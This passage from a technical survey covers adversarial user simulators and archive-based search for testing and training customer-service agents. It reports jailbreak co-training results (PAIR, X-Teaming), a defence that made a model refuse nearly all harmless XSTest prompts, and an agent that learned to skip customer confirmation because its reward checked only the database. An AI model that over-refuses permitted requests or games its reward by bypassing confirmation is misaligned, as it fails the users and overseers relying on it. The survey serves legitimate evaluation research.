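Candidates in the same cell can still behave differently. Canaan and colleagues found that players from different runs that occupied the same cell chose the same action in only 62% of game situations. Likewise, all nine cells in an archive of shoppers could contain people who want refunds, because the type of request isn't one of the archive's axes.

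Each added axis multiplies the number of cells to test. Five axes with three levels each give 243 cells, about twice SEAD's 120 starting states. Testing one candidate per cell, at 50 conversations each, would take 12,150 conversations. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe a variant of MAP-Elites that fixes the number of regions in advance and spreads them evenly, however many axes there are.

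A user's position on an axis can also depend on the agent. If the agent needs only one question, Mei never gets to the point of complaining, so she looks patient. Canaan and colleagues had a similar problem with an agent that chose its strategy according to its partner's cell. It averaged 12.99 points out of 25 when told the correct cell, and one general strategy averaged 12.25. When the agent had to estimate the cell during play, it averaged only 10.37, apparently because its own moves changed how its partner behaved. To keep users from changing cells as the agent learns, a developer could measure their behavior with a frozen agent and use the current agent only for the score.

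### What each cell should keep

Scoring users by how often the agent fails is reasonable for an archive that will test a finished agent, but it makes mistakes in the validity check permanent. If the check accepts a shopper who is impossible to satisfy, the agent fails with her every time, so no other shopper can score higher and replace her. Over a long search, such users could fill more and more of the archive's cells.

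Using regret as the score would make an impossible shopper easy to replace, but every candidate would also have to talk to the reference agent, doubling the number of conversations.

Learnability, p(1 − p), needs only the current agent. It suits an archive for training because users lose their cells once the agent has mastered them. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, used it in an archive of mathematics problems that changed while a model trained on them. They estimated it from K attempts as

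estimated learnability = K / (K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

where p̂ is the observed success rate. The factor K / (K − 1) corrects for the tendency of small samples to underestimate p(1 − p). With five attempts, the estimate can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.3, so many candidates will tie. Learnability also gives zero to fair users who are still too hard, so a developer should save them outside the archive and try them again later.

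### Changing a persona without breaking the task

Fontaine and Nikolaidis could mutate their scenarios by adding small random numbers to the positions of objects and the path of the joystick. A persona is text, so a language model has to rewrite it. Samvelyan and colleagues (2024) combined MAP-Elites with language-model rewriting in *Rainbow Teaming* to build a varied archive of prompts for finding weaknesses in a model. Röpke and colleagues borrowed this approach. Their program picks a low-scoring cell and has a language model rewrite a good problem from another cell to fit it. A filter rejects rewrites that are too similar to the original.

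They used three kinds of rewrite: changing a problem's setting, adding an irrelevant sentence, and changing the mathematics. Only the third should change the answer. Similarly, in a shop, changing Mei's manner or having her mention her cat doesn't change the correct database, but changing which item she returns does.

Even rewrites that should keep the answer the same often produced invalid problems. GPT-5 mini classified 22% of problems as invalid when an untrained model changed only the setting, and 44% when it used all three kinds of rewrite. To limit this, Röpke and colleagues favored problems that had been rewritten fewer times and regularly put original problems back into some cells. During development, smaller models also rewrote some problems in Spanish without being asked to.

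Another option is to evolve the program that generates the personas. In *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), the search system AlphaEvolve uses a language model to edit the generator's code and prompts over 500 rounds. Each version writes 25 personas for a given situation, such as personas of customers who use food delivery apps in London. The personas answer a questionnaire, and the generator's score depends on six measures of how widely their answers vary.

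On ten new questionnaires, the best generator scored 0.82 for coverage. Personas drawn from a dataset based on US demographics scored 0.73, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity scored 0.65. These scores measure variety in questionnaire answers, and personas with different opinions about food may still ask for a refund in much the same way, especially when one language model plays them all. The personas would probably be more useful as starting candidates for an archive than as a replacement for one.

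### From a full archive to a realistic mix

An archive gives every cell one place, however rare its users are. Suppose a longer search fills the nine cells, and the developer sorts recorded conversations into the same cells to see how common each type is. The table gives the agent's failure rate with the stored shopper, followed by the share of real shoppers in that cell:

| | Gives every fact at once | Gives some facts | States only her request |
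|---|---|---|---|
| Never complains | 0.1 (30%) | 0.2 (25%) | 0.3 (10%) |
| Complains after five questions | 0.1 (15%) | 0.3 (8%) | 0.5 (5%) |
| Complains after two questions | 0.2 (4%) | 0.6 (2%) | 0.8 (1%) |

If the nine shoppers appear equally often, the agent fails 34% of the time. Weighting them by their real shares lowers the failure rate to 20%. Paglieri and colleagues argue that a population covering every type can always be resampled to match a target mix.

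But weighting corrects only how often each cell appears. If failure is the score, each cell contains the hardest valid shopper the search found, who may be much harder than a typical shopper of that type, so the real failure rate could be well below 20%. To estimate it, a developer would also need ordinary shoppers from each cell. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues note that a cell can hold more than one candidate, so an archive could keep both an ordinary and a difficult shopper in each.

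For training, rare users should appear more often than in real life but not as often as everyone else. One way is to draw cell c with probability

P(c) = (1 − λ) × real share of c + λ × learnability of c / total learnability

With λ at 0.5, shoppers who state only their request and complain after two questions make up 5.6% of training conversations, compared with 1% in real life and 11% with equal weights. The most common type of shopper makes up 18%. Röpke and colleagues had no real population of problems to match, so they favored recent problems with high learnability.

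### Evidence that the search finds more failures

In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's experiments, a simulated person steers a robot arm toward one of two or three bottles while the robot guesses which one she wants and helps her reach it. The search varied the positions of the bottles and five points on the person's path. A scenario scored higher the longer the robot took, up to a limit of ten seconds. One archive's axes were the distance between two bottles and how far the person strayed from a straight path.

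After 10,000 scenarios, MAP-Elites had filled an average of 63.0% of the cells over five trials. Random sampling filled 48.4%, and a standard optimizer searching for the worst scenario filled 38.9%. When the second axis was an estimate of how rationally the person was steering, the figures were 62.8%, 22.3% and 24.8%. Random sampling did poorly because random positions and paths mostly give similar values on the axes.

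The search also uncovered an unexpected failure. If one bottle stood directly behind the other, the robot stopped at the nearer one even when the person steered almost perfectly toward the farther one. The researchers traced this partly to the robot's cost function, and removing one term from it fixed the problem. They also reproduced some of the failures on a real robot with a person at the joystick. However, the simulated person pushed less hard as she neared each point on her path. A real person could push harder and eventually reach the right bottle, so the simulation exaggerated how serious the failure was.

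Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, apply a simpler search to customer-service agents. Their method, DIVERT, has no archive and no axes. It looks for varied replies within conversations that have already taken place:

1. Run several complete conversations for each task, saving the full state before every user message.
2. Ask a language model which user message, if changed, would most affect what the agent does next.
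3. Generate three alternative messages that keep the user's goal.
4. Choose the one least similar in meaning to the original.
5. Restore the saved state and continue the conversation from the new message.

Nakash and colleagues tested this on the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ-bench. In the main tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b played the user, and the agent was either the same model or Gemini 2.5 Flash. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, they also compared 12 complete conversations per task with eight complete conversations and four branches, and added the parts of the method one at a time:

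| Method | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 complete conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| Branches at chosen points | 15.1 | 75 |
| With new user messages written to challenge the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
| With the least similar message chosen | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching alone, which avoids repeating the start of a conversation, produced more than half of the gain in failures per token. Without new messages, branching found failures in fewer tasks than the baseline did. The full method found failures in an average of three more tasks per domain, and choosing the least similar message accounted for one of them. The baseline already found a failure in about 84% of tasks, which left little room for improvement.

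The simulated user may have caused some of these failures. A language model judged whether each user message in the airline domain served the task's purpose. It judged that 25.3% of DIVERT's messages didn't, compared with 28.1% of the original messages. DIVERT therefore didn't make the users less faithful to their goals, but both figures are high. The judge saw each message without the rest of the conversation, so it may have rejected some harmless ones. Nakash and colleagues didn't use this check to remove failures from their counts.

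An example from DIVERT shows why such a check matters. A customer wants to cancel a flight but can't prove she has insurance, and the agent refuses. DIVERT replaces her message with one giving an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the flight even though its records show no insurance. The agent should have relied on the records. But if the customer's instruction doesn't mention a number, DIVERT has turned an honest customer into one who invents evidence.

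### Evidence that training on the results helps

Neither of these search experiments trained an agent on the failures it found. DÉJÀQ did train on its archive, though with mathematics problems instead of users. Röpke and colleagues sorted word problems into eight settings, such as personal life or science, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO while the archive changed. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved:

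| Training | Basic word problems | With two extra clauses | MATH-500 | Unusual problems written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 62.6 | 68.0 | 86.6 |
| Original problems, chosen at random | 85.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 | 81.6 |
| Archive without rewriting | 87.6 | 46.4 | 63.2 | 79.6 |
| Archive with new settings | 94.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 |
| Archive with all three kinds of rewrite | 94.1 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 89.0 |

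The version in the third row also kept the most learnable problems, but it could draw only on the original collection and ended up worse than the untrained model. Choosing problems by learnability was therefore not enough, and the improvement depended on new problems. But no version trained on rewritten problems without an archive, so the experiment doesn't show whether sorting problems into cells helped.

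The gains over the untrained model are also less impressive than those over the other training methods. The clear gain was on basic problems, which most resembled the training data. On MATH-500 and the unusual problems, the best version led by 1.6 and 2.4 points, within the margins of error of about 4 and 3 points.

Röpke and colleagues also found that learnability became a worse filter as the model improved. Problems with high learnability were less likely than others to be invalid with the untrained model, but more likely with the trained models. The researchers suspect that a stronger model leaves fewer new, correct problems of the right difficulty, so faulty ones make up a larger share of what remains.

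Something similar could happen with simulated shoppers. If Mei's request is ambiguous and the agent guesses correctly half the time, her learnability is the highest possible, so she keeps her cell while the agent masters the shoppers around her whose requests are clearer. A developer who trains on an archive should therefore recheck throughout training that its users are valid, especially those who stay in their cells the longest.

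## Measuring robustness and helpfulness

An agent trained with difficult simulated users will usually do better with those same users. The developer also needs to know whether it does better with difficult users it wasn't trained with, and whether it has become worse with other users. A single success rate can't show either, so the test has to compare several agents, each with several kinds of user.

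### Which agents to compare

A fair test trains at least three copies of the same agent: one with a single frozen simulator, one with a frozen simulator whose users the developer has varied by hand, and one with the adversarial simulator. Without the first copy, nobody can tell whether the adversary helped or the agent only needed more practice, which is the problem with RL-ADA's results. Comparing the second and third copies shows how much of the benefit required a simulator that learns.

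The copies should also use the same amount of computation. This is harder to arrange than an equal number of updates because the adversary has to train too. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write harmful requests and resist them at the same time, which took 44% to 48% longer than training it on a fixed set of attacks. A developer can test the frozen-simulator agent after the same number of updates as the adversarially trained agent, and again after it has used as much computing time as the whole adversarial run. If it has caught up by the second test, the adversary gave no benefit beyond what more training with the frozen simulator would provide.

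Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, tested a method that credits the agent for each stretch of a conversation according to how the simulated user reacts next. Their simulator never learns, but the comparison is well matched because agents trained with and without this credit shared a starting model, simulator, training data and settings, and the researchers trained each version three times. For the 8-billion-parameter model, average success over nine customer-service domains rose from 34.7% to 40.6% with the method, which was ahead in all three pairs of runs. But success on the original retail tasks of τ-bench, one of the two domains used in reinforcement learning, fell from 52.2% to 43.8%. An average can hide such a loss, so developers should look at each domain separately.

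Training each agent more than once is worthwhile because scores can vary between runs. In *Not Every User Says It All*, three runs of one configuration scored 69.1%, 71.8% and 75.2% on the same test. A developer who trained each agent only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement caused by the adversary.

### Which users to test them with

Each kind of test user answers a different question:

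| Test user | What success shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | The agent still does its everyday work | Says nothing about difficult users |
| The training adversary | The agent has learned to handle its training partner | May reflect familiarity alone |
| Hand-written difficult users kept out of training | The agent handles known problems | Covers only what the writers foresaw |
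| A new adversary trained against the finished agent | Few weaknesses are easy to find | The adversary may be weak, or may cheat |
| Simulators from other model families | The gains don't depend on one simulator's quirks | Language models share many habits |
| People | The gains carry over to human conversation | Expensive, and few people will be difficult |

StressSim's searches showed that users who are hard for one agent are often easy for another, so each agent needs its own new adversary. These adversaries should all start from the same simulator and train for the same number of conversations. Only failures in valid conversations should count. Otherwise, the agent's score will depend on how often the adversary withheld necessary information, such as an order number.

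People should talk to a randomly assigned agent without knowing how it was trained. Some can bring their own requests, and others can follow written instructions to play a difficult customer, since a small sample of volunteers might not include any.

### Reading the cross-play matrix

Cross-play means testing an agent with simulators it didn't train with. The results fit in a matrix with one row for each agent and one column for each kind of user. In this invented example, the last two rows are alternative outcomes of the same adversarial training:

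| Agent trained with | Ordinary users | Training adversary | New adversary | Unseen difficult users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen simulator | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Hand-varied users | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Adversary, familiarity only | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Adversary, real robustness | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Scores against the training adversary don't distinguish the agents in the last two rows. With unseen difficult users, the agent that has only become familiar with its opponent scores 0.36, practically the same as the agent trained with a frozen simulator, while the robust agent scores 0.60.

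Training with hand-varied users raises the score with unseen difficult users from 0.35 to 0.50, so even in the good outcome, 15 of the 25 points gained were available without training a simulator. Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons along a row, because a low score with the new adversary may only mean that it simulates harder users.

### What robustness can cost

An agent can become harder to defeat by becoming less useful, for example by refusing every unusual request. The same conversations can show several such costs:

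| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Lost success | Success with ordinary users, in each domain |
| Refusals | Share of permitted requests that the agent refuses or hands to a person |
| Needless questions | Questions per conversation whose answers the agent already had |
| Length | Turns and words on both sides, for tasks that both agents complete |
| Suspicion of honest users | Extra checks and refusals for honest users who resemble attackers |

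A success score like τ-bench's doesn't measure most of these. An agent that asks Mei Davis for her order number three times and then returns the right bottle still gets full reward.

Evaluations should test separately whether an agent is too suspicious of honest users, because ordinary users rarely look like attackers. TACT-Bench's pairs of attackers and honest customers suit this test well. Even a small rate of false alarms matters when attackers are rare. If one customer in 100 is an attacker, and the agent blocks 90% of attackers and 5% of honest customers, it turns away an average of 5.5 honest customers for every attacker it stops.

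### How many users have to be difficult

Whether a gain with difficult users justifies a loss with ordinary ones depends on how common the difficult ones are. In the matrix, the agent trained with a frozen simulator scores 0.80 with ordinary users and 0.35 with difficult ones. The robust agent scores 0.74 and 0.60. If a share d of users is difficult, their overall success rates are

frozen simulator: 0.80(1 − d) + 0.35d = 0.80 − 0.45d

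adversary: 0.74(1 − d) + 0.60d = 0.74 − 0.14d

The two are equal when

d = ordinary loss / (ordinary loss + difficult gain) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.25) ≈ 0.19

The adversarially trained agent therefore has a higher overall success rate only if more than about 19% of users are difficult. If 5% of users are difficult, it succeeds 73.3% of the time and the other agent succeeds 77.8% of the time. A benchmark with equal numbers of ordinary and difficult users would rank the adversarially trained agent higher, at 67.0% to 57.5%.

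The hand-varied agent performs best of the three when between 6% and 33% of users are difficult. The frozen-simulator agent is better below that range, and the adversarially trained agent is better above it. For a shop where a fifth of customers are difficult, training with the hand-written users would therefore be the best option.

Failures can also differ in severity. If a failure with a difficult user is three times as bad as one with an ordinary user, the break-even share between the frozen and adversarial agents falls from 19% to 7%. If a failure with an ordinary user is three times as bad, the share rises to 42%.

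The calculation needs a lot of data. If each success rate is measured over 200 conversations, the loss of 0.06 with ordinary users has a margin of error of about 0.08. Even if the gain of 0.25 were exact, the break-even share could be anywhere from zero to about 36%. With 2,000 conversations, the range narrows to between 12% and 26%. The difficult users in the test also have to resemble the ones the developer counts in real conversations, because an adversary's hardest customers are much rarer than customers who are merely impatient.

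### Users whose words don't all arrive

*Not Every User Says It All* tests directly whether training with harder users helps an agent serve them. The harder users are cooperative, but some of what they say gets lost. After the opening message, a program replaces each sentence with the word "inaudible", with a probability of 20% or 40%. The simulator isn't told about the replacements, so Mei might give her order number and assume that the agent has it.

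The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters by GRPO, on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings. They then tested every agent both with complete replies and with hidden sentences. These are the success rates for the larger model, in percent:

| Replies in training | τ²-bench, complete | τ²-bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
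|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% hidden | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% hidden | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Mixture of 0%, 20% and 40% | 51.0 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Gradual rise from 0% to 40% | 52.9 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 75.4 |

Training with complete replies also improved performance with incomplete ones, and adding incomplete replies to the training gave no reliable further improvement. The best mixture beat complete replies alone by 1.9 points on τ²-bench and 3.2 on ToolWOZ, well within the 6.1-point spread between repeated runs. For the smaller model, some differences in favour of training with hidden sentences were larger, up to 5.7 points, but still within that spread.

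The table also shows that a smaller drop in success doesn't necessarily mean greater robustness. On τ²-bench, the agent trained with 20% of sentences hidden loses 4.9 points when 40% are hidden in the test, while the agent trained with complete replies loses 12.7. The first agent's drop is smaller because it starts almost nine points lower, and it still does slightly worse than the second when 40% are hidden.

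When an agent asks people to repeat themselves seems to matter more than how often it asks. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, but success barely changed. To see what would have helped, the researchers copied 150 ToolWOZ conversations at points where the program seemed to have hidden something important, then continued each copy in different ways. Restoring the hidden reply raised the average reward by 11.0 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every hidden sentence recovered only 12%. An audit later found labelling errors in 45 of the 150 cases, and in the remaining 105 a single request recovered 25%.

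Both kinds of training had side effects that the success rate did not measure. The τ²-bench reward checks only the final database, and the agent trained with complete replies learned to skip confirmation. When the program hid the customer's "yes", this agent went ahead 78% of the time, compared with 18% before training. The agent trained with 40% hidden made its users talk more. Even when nothing was hidden, its users produced 28.7 sentences per conversation, compared with 19.1 for the other agent.

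### What better credit assignment added

The researchers then propose a different training method, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO). Before each action, the agent writes a private note listing what the task needs, what is still missing and what its last tool calls returned. The program finds turns in different attempts at the same task whose notes describe the same situation, and compares how those attempts ended:

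credit = attempt's usual GRPO advantage + (discounted result − average for that situation) / standard deviation of the task's rewards

The discount multiplies the final reward by 0.95 for every remaining turn. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each attempt's usual advantage is +1 or −1. In three attempts, the agent reaches a point where it has found a restaurant but doesn't know the day. In two of these, it asks for the day and succeeds, after four more turns in one and eight in the other. In the third, it tries to book without the day and fails. The discounted results are 0.81, 0.66 and 0, so the credits for that turn are about +1.64, +1.34 and −1.99. Ordinary GRPO would give +1, +1 and −1.

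Before using STAGPO, the agent trained briefly to imitate 33 of its own successful conversations. The main comparisons are with GRPO agents that skipped this step, but the paper also gives results for GRPO agents that took it. These are the success rates with 40% of sentences hidden in both training and testing:

| Benchmark and model | GRPO without imitation | GRPO after imitation | STAGPO after imitation |
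|---|---|---|---|
| ToolWOZ, 2 billion | 72.0 | 62.5 | 76.8 |
| ToolWOZ, 4 billion | 74.8 | 77.2 | 81.5 |
| τ²-bench, 2 billion | 24.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 |

On τ²-bench, STAGPO's 16.6-point gain over GRPO shrinks to one point when both agents have the same starting point. STAGPO also used a different reward on that benchmark, which gave credit for partly correct changes. The ToolWOZ evidence is better. All three STAGPO runs with the smaller model beat every competing method's score, and writing the notes without using them to group turns gave only 60.1%. But STAGPO depends on the imitation step. Without it, the smaller model scored 67.1%, below plain GRPO.

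With STAGPO, training with incomplete replies helps the smaller model modestly. When sentences were hidden, it scored 76.8% after such training and 72.9% after training with complete replies. The larger model scored 81.5% and 80.8%, respectively. Most of the benefit therefore came from better credit assignment, and little from the harder users. All these simulated users also leave an "inaudible" marker where something is missing, whereas a customer who forgets to mention a price limit leaves no marker.

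### Changing only the simulator

A stronger test replaces simulated users with people. Suh and colleagues did this after training assistants that differed only in the frozen simulator used to train them. All the simulators in their main comparison came from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first was only prompted to act as a user. The second began with a real user's opening message, and the third also received a personality, such as impatience. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on the user's side of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

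Language models judged each conversation during training. The scores below use the same reward in new conversations, out of 100:

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with the prompted simulator | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Simulator fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

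A developer who tested only with the prompted simulator would see a 20-point improvement and a tie between the trained assistants. In the other rows, the two differ by almost ten points. Judging by the test with the later simulator, about eight of the 20 points gained by the assistant trained with the prompted simulator were specific to that simulator.

The assistant trained with the prompted simulator still gained about 12 points with that unfamiliar simulator, but people chose it over the untrained assistant only about half the time. It may have learned to suit both the simulator and the judges. Suh and colleagues used different judges for WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, and the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one was 55.4%. New simulators and new judges each brought the estimate closer to the human result, but neither fully replaced evaluation by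 people.

In the human study, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least five turns. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the prompted simulator (95% confidence interval 53.4% to 61.1%) and 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%). These intervals account for differences between people but not between training runs, because the researchers trained only one assistant per simulator.

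Making the prompted simulator more realistic improved the trained assistant's results on WildBench, but using a bigger model for that simulator didn't. Real opening messages raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 55.4% to 59.9%, and personalities raised it to 61.3%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator gave a win rate of 68.4%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 75.0%.

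The better assistant didn't seem to lose problem-solving ability, since its results on mathematics and coding weren't significantly different from those of the assistant trained with the prompted simulator. Some participants found its responses too long when they wanted something brief. The study measured preferences in writing tasks, so it doesn't show whether the same simulator would train an agent to handle refunds correctly or trust honest customers.

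### Safety and refusals after co-training

The fullest measurements of lost helpfulness come from safety training. Liu and colleagues compared a model that trained against a learning attacker with one that trained on fixed attacks. They call the co-training method Self-RedTeam. In some versions, they mixed in supervised training on the original model's own answers to preserve its general abilities. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

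| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Learning attacker | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, with supervised training | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Learning attacker, with supervised training | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

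Training against the learning attacker produced a much safer model than training against fixed attacks. General helpfulness, which AlpacaEval measures by comparing answers with GPT-4o's, fell by about 15 points in both cases. The loss evidently came from training only for safety, regardless of the type of attack. Supervised training restored helpfulness but removed some of the protection.

When both versions included supervised training, the learning attacker reduced the model's answer rate on harmless requests by 1.9 percentage points and increased the rate at which it stopped harmful ones by 13.3 points. If the two kinds of mistake mattered equally, the method would be worthwhile only when more than 12.5% of requests were harmful, which is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.133). Disguised attacks make up a far smaller share of requests to most assistants, so for them the method is worthwhile only if a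 successful attack does more damage than a needless refusal.

The loss of helpfulness varied with the starting model. The share of harmless requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%, even with the supervised training. For a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

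Results for LLM-LAT, a rival defence, show why safety should not be measured alone. Liu and colleagues report that it made the Llama model almost perfect at avoiding harmful answers. But the share of prompts the model answered on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can sound dangerous, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

They also tried attack methods that adapt to the model's replies. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a single-message method called PAIR succeeded 10.8% of the time after co-training, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Both comparisons are with the model before co-training, so they don't show whether training on fixed attacks would have worked just as well. The weaker result, against X-Teaming, is more relevant to customer-service agents because their conversations usually last several turns.

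### Gains and costs in the other studies

Few of the other studies measure both sides of the trade. StressSim is included as a test of agents rather than a training method:

| Study | Main result | Evaluator and sample | Measure of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ADA, by Narayanan and colleagues | Strict passes rose from 25% to 50% | Program and model judge; 12 scenarios, two runs | Right tool and procedure; no separate score for ordinary customers |
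| SEAD, by Dai and colleagues | Persuaded owners rose from 38.7% to 52.0% | Frozen model; owners drawn from 120 starting states | Whether the owner agreed |
| StressSim, by Sharma and colleagues | Pass^4 on retail fell from 0.320 to 0.100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Database check; 50 tasks, five conversations each | Ordinary success, for comparison |
| *MIMESIS* | Average score 3.4 points higher than after training with GPT-5.5 | Nine unseen simulators, eight environments | Task scores; the coached agent became less persuasive with some users |
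| EAU, by Cai and colleagues | 0.600 on ColBench, against 0.200 for plain PPO | Code tests; repeated tests of one agent | Correct functions, and how often the agent asks |
| Yu and colleagues | Up to 14% more success after co-training | Unseen simulators on three benchmarks, and people | Task success |
| GPT-Red, by Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one class of attacks, GPT-5.1 5.2% | Attacks from a trained model | In training, defenders also had to finish their task |

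The results can't be ranked by size because they use different baselines and metrics. Yu and colleagues ran the only study in the table that tested a trained agent with people.

Testing with several types of hostile user doesn't fill the gap on refusals either. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) reports that its agent beat the alternatives with users who contradict themselves, attack it emotionally or try to trick it into harmful answers. It also tests the agent with user types that were missing from the simulator's training. But such a test would also need an honest counterpart for each user who tries to trick the agent.

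RL-ADA comes closest to answering the question, but Narayanan and colleagues don't report how often the trained agent refuses or needlessly transfers a cooperative customer. They suggest that companies require a win rate of at least 90% against the latest adversary in critical scenarios, such as fraud, before releasing an agent. They also mention minimum scores for each group of customers as a possible future rule. A minimum for cooperative customers would be easy to check by having the first and final agents each handle all 78 banking problems from a customer who simply states what is wrong. A program could then count wrong tool choices, needless transfers and extra questions.
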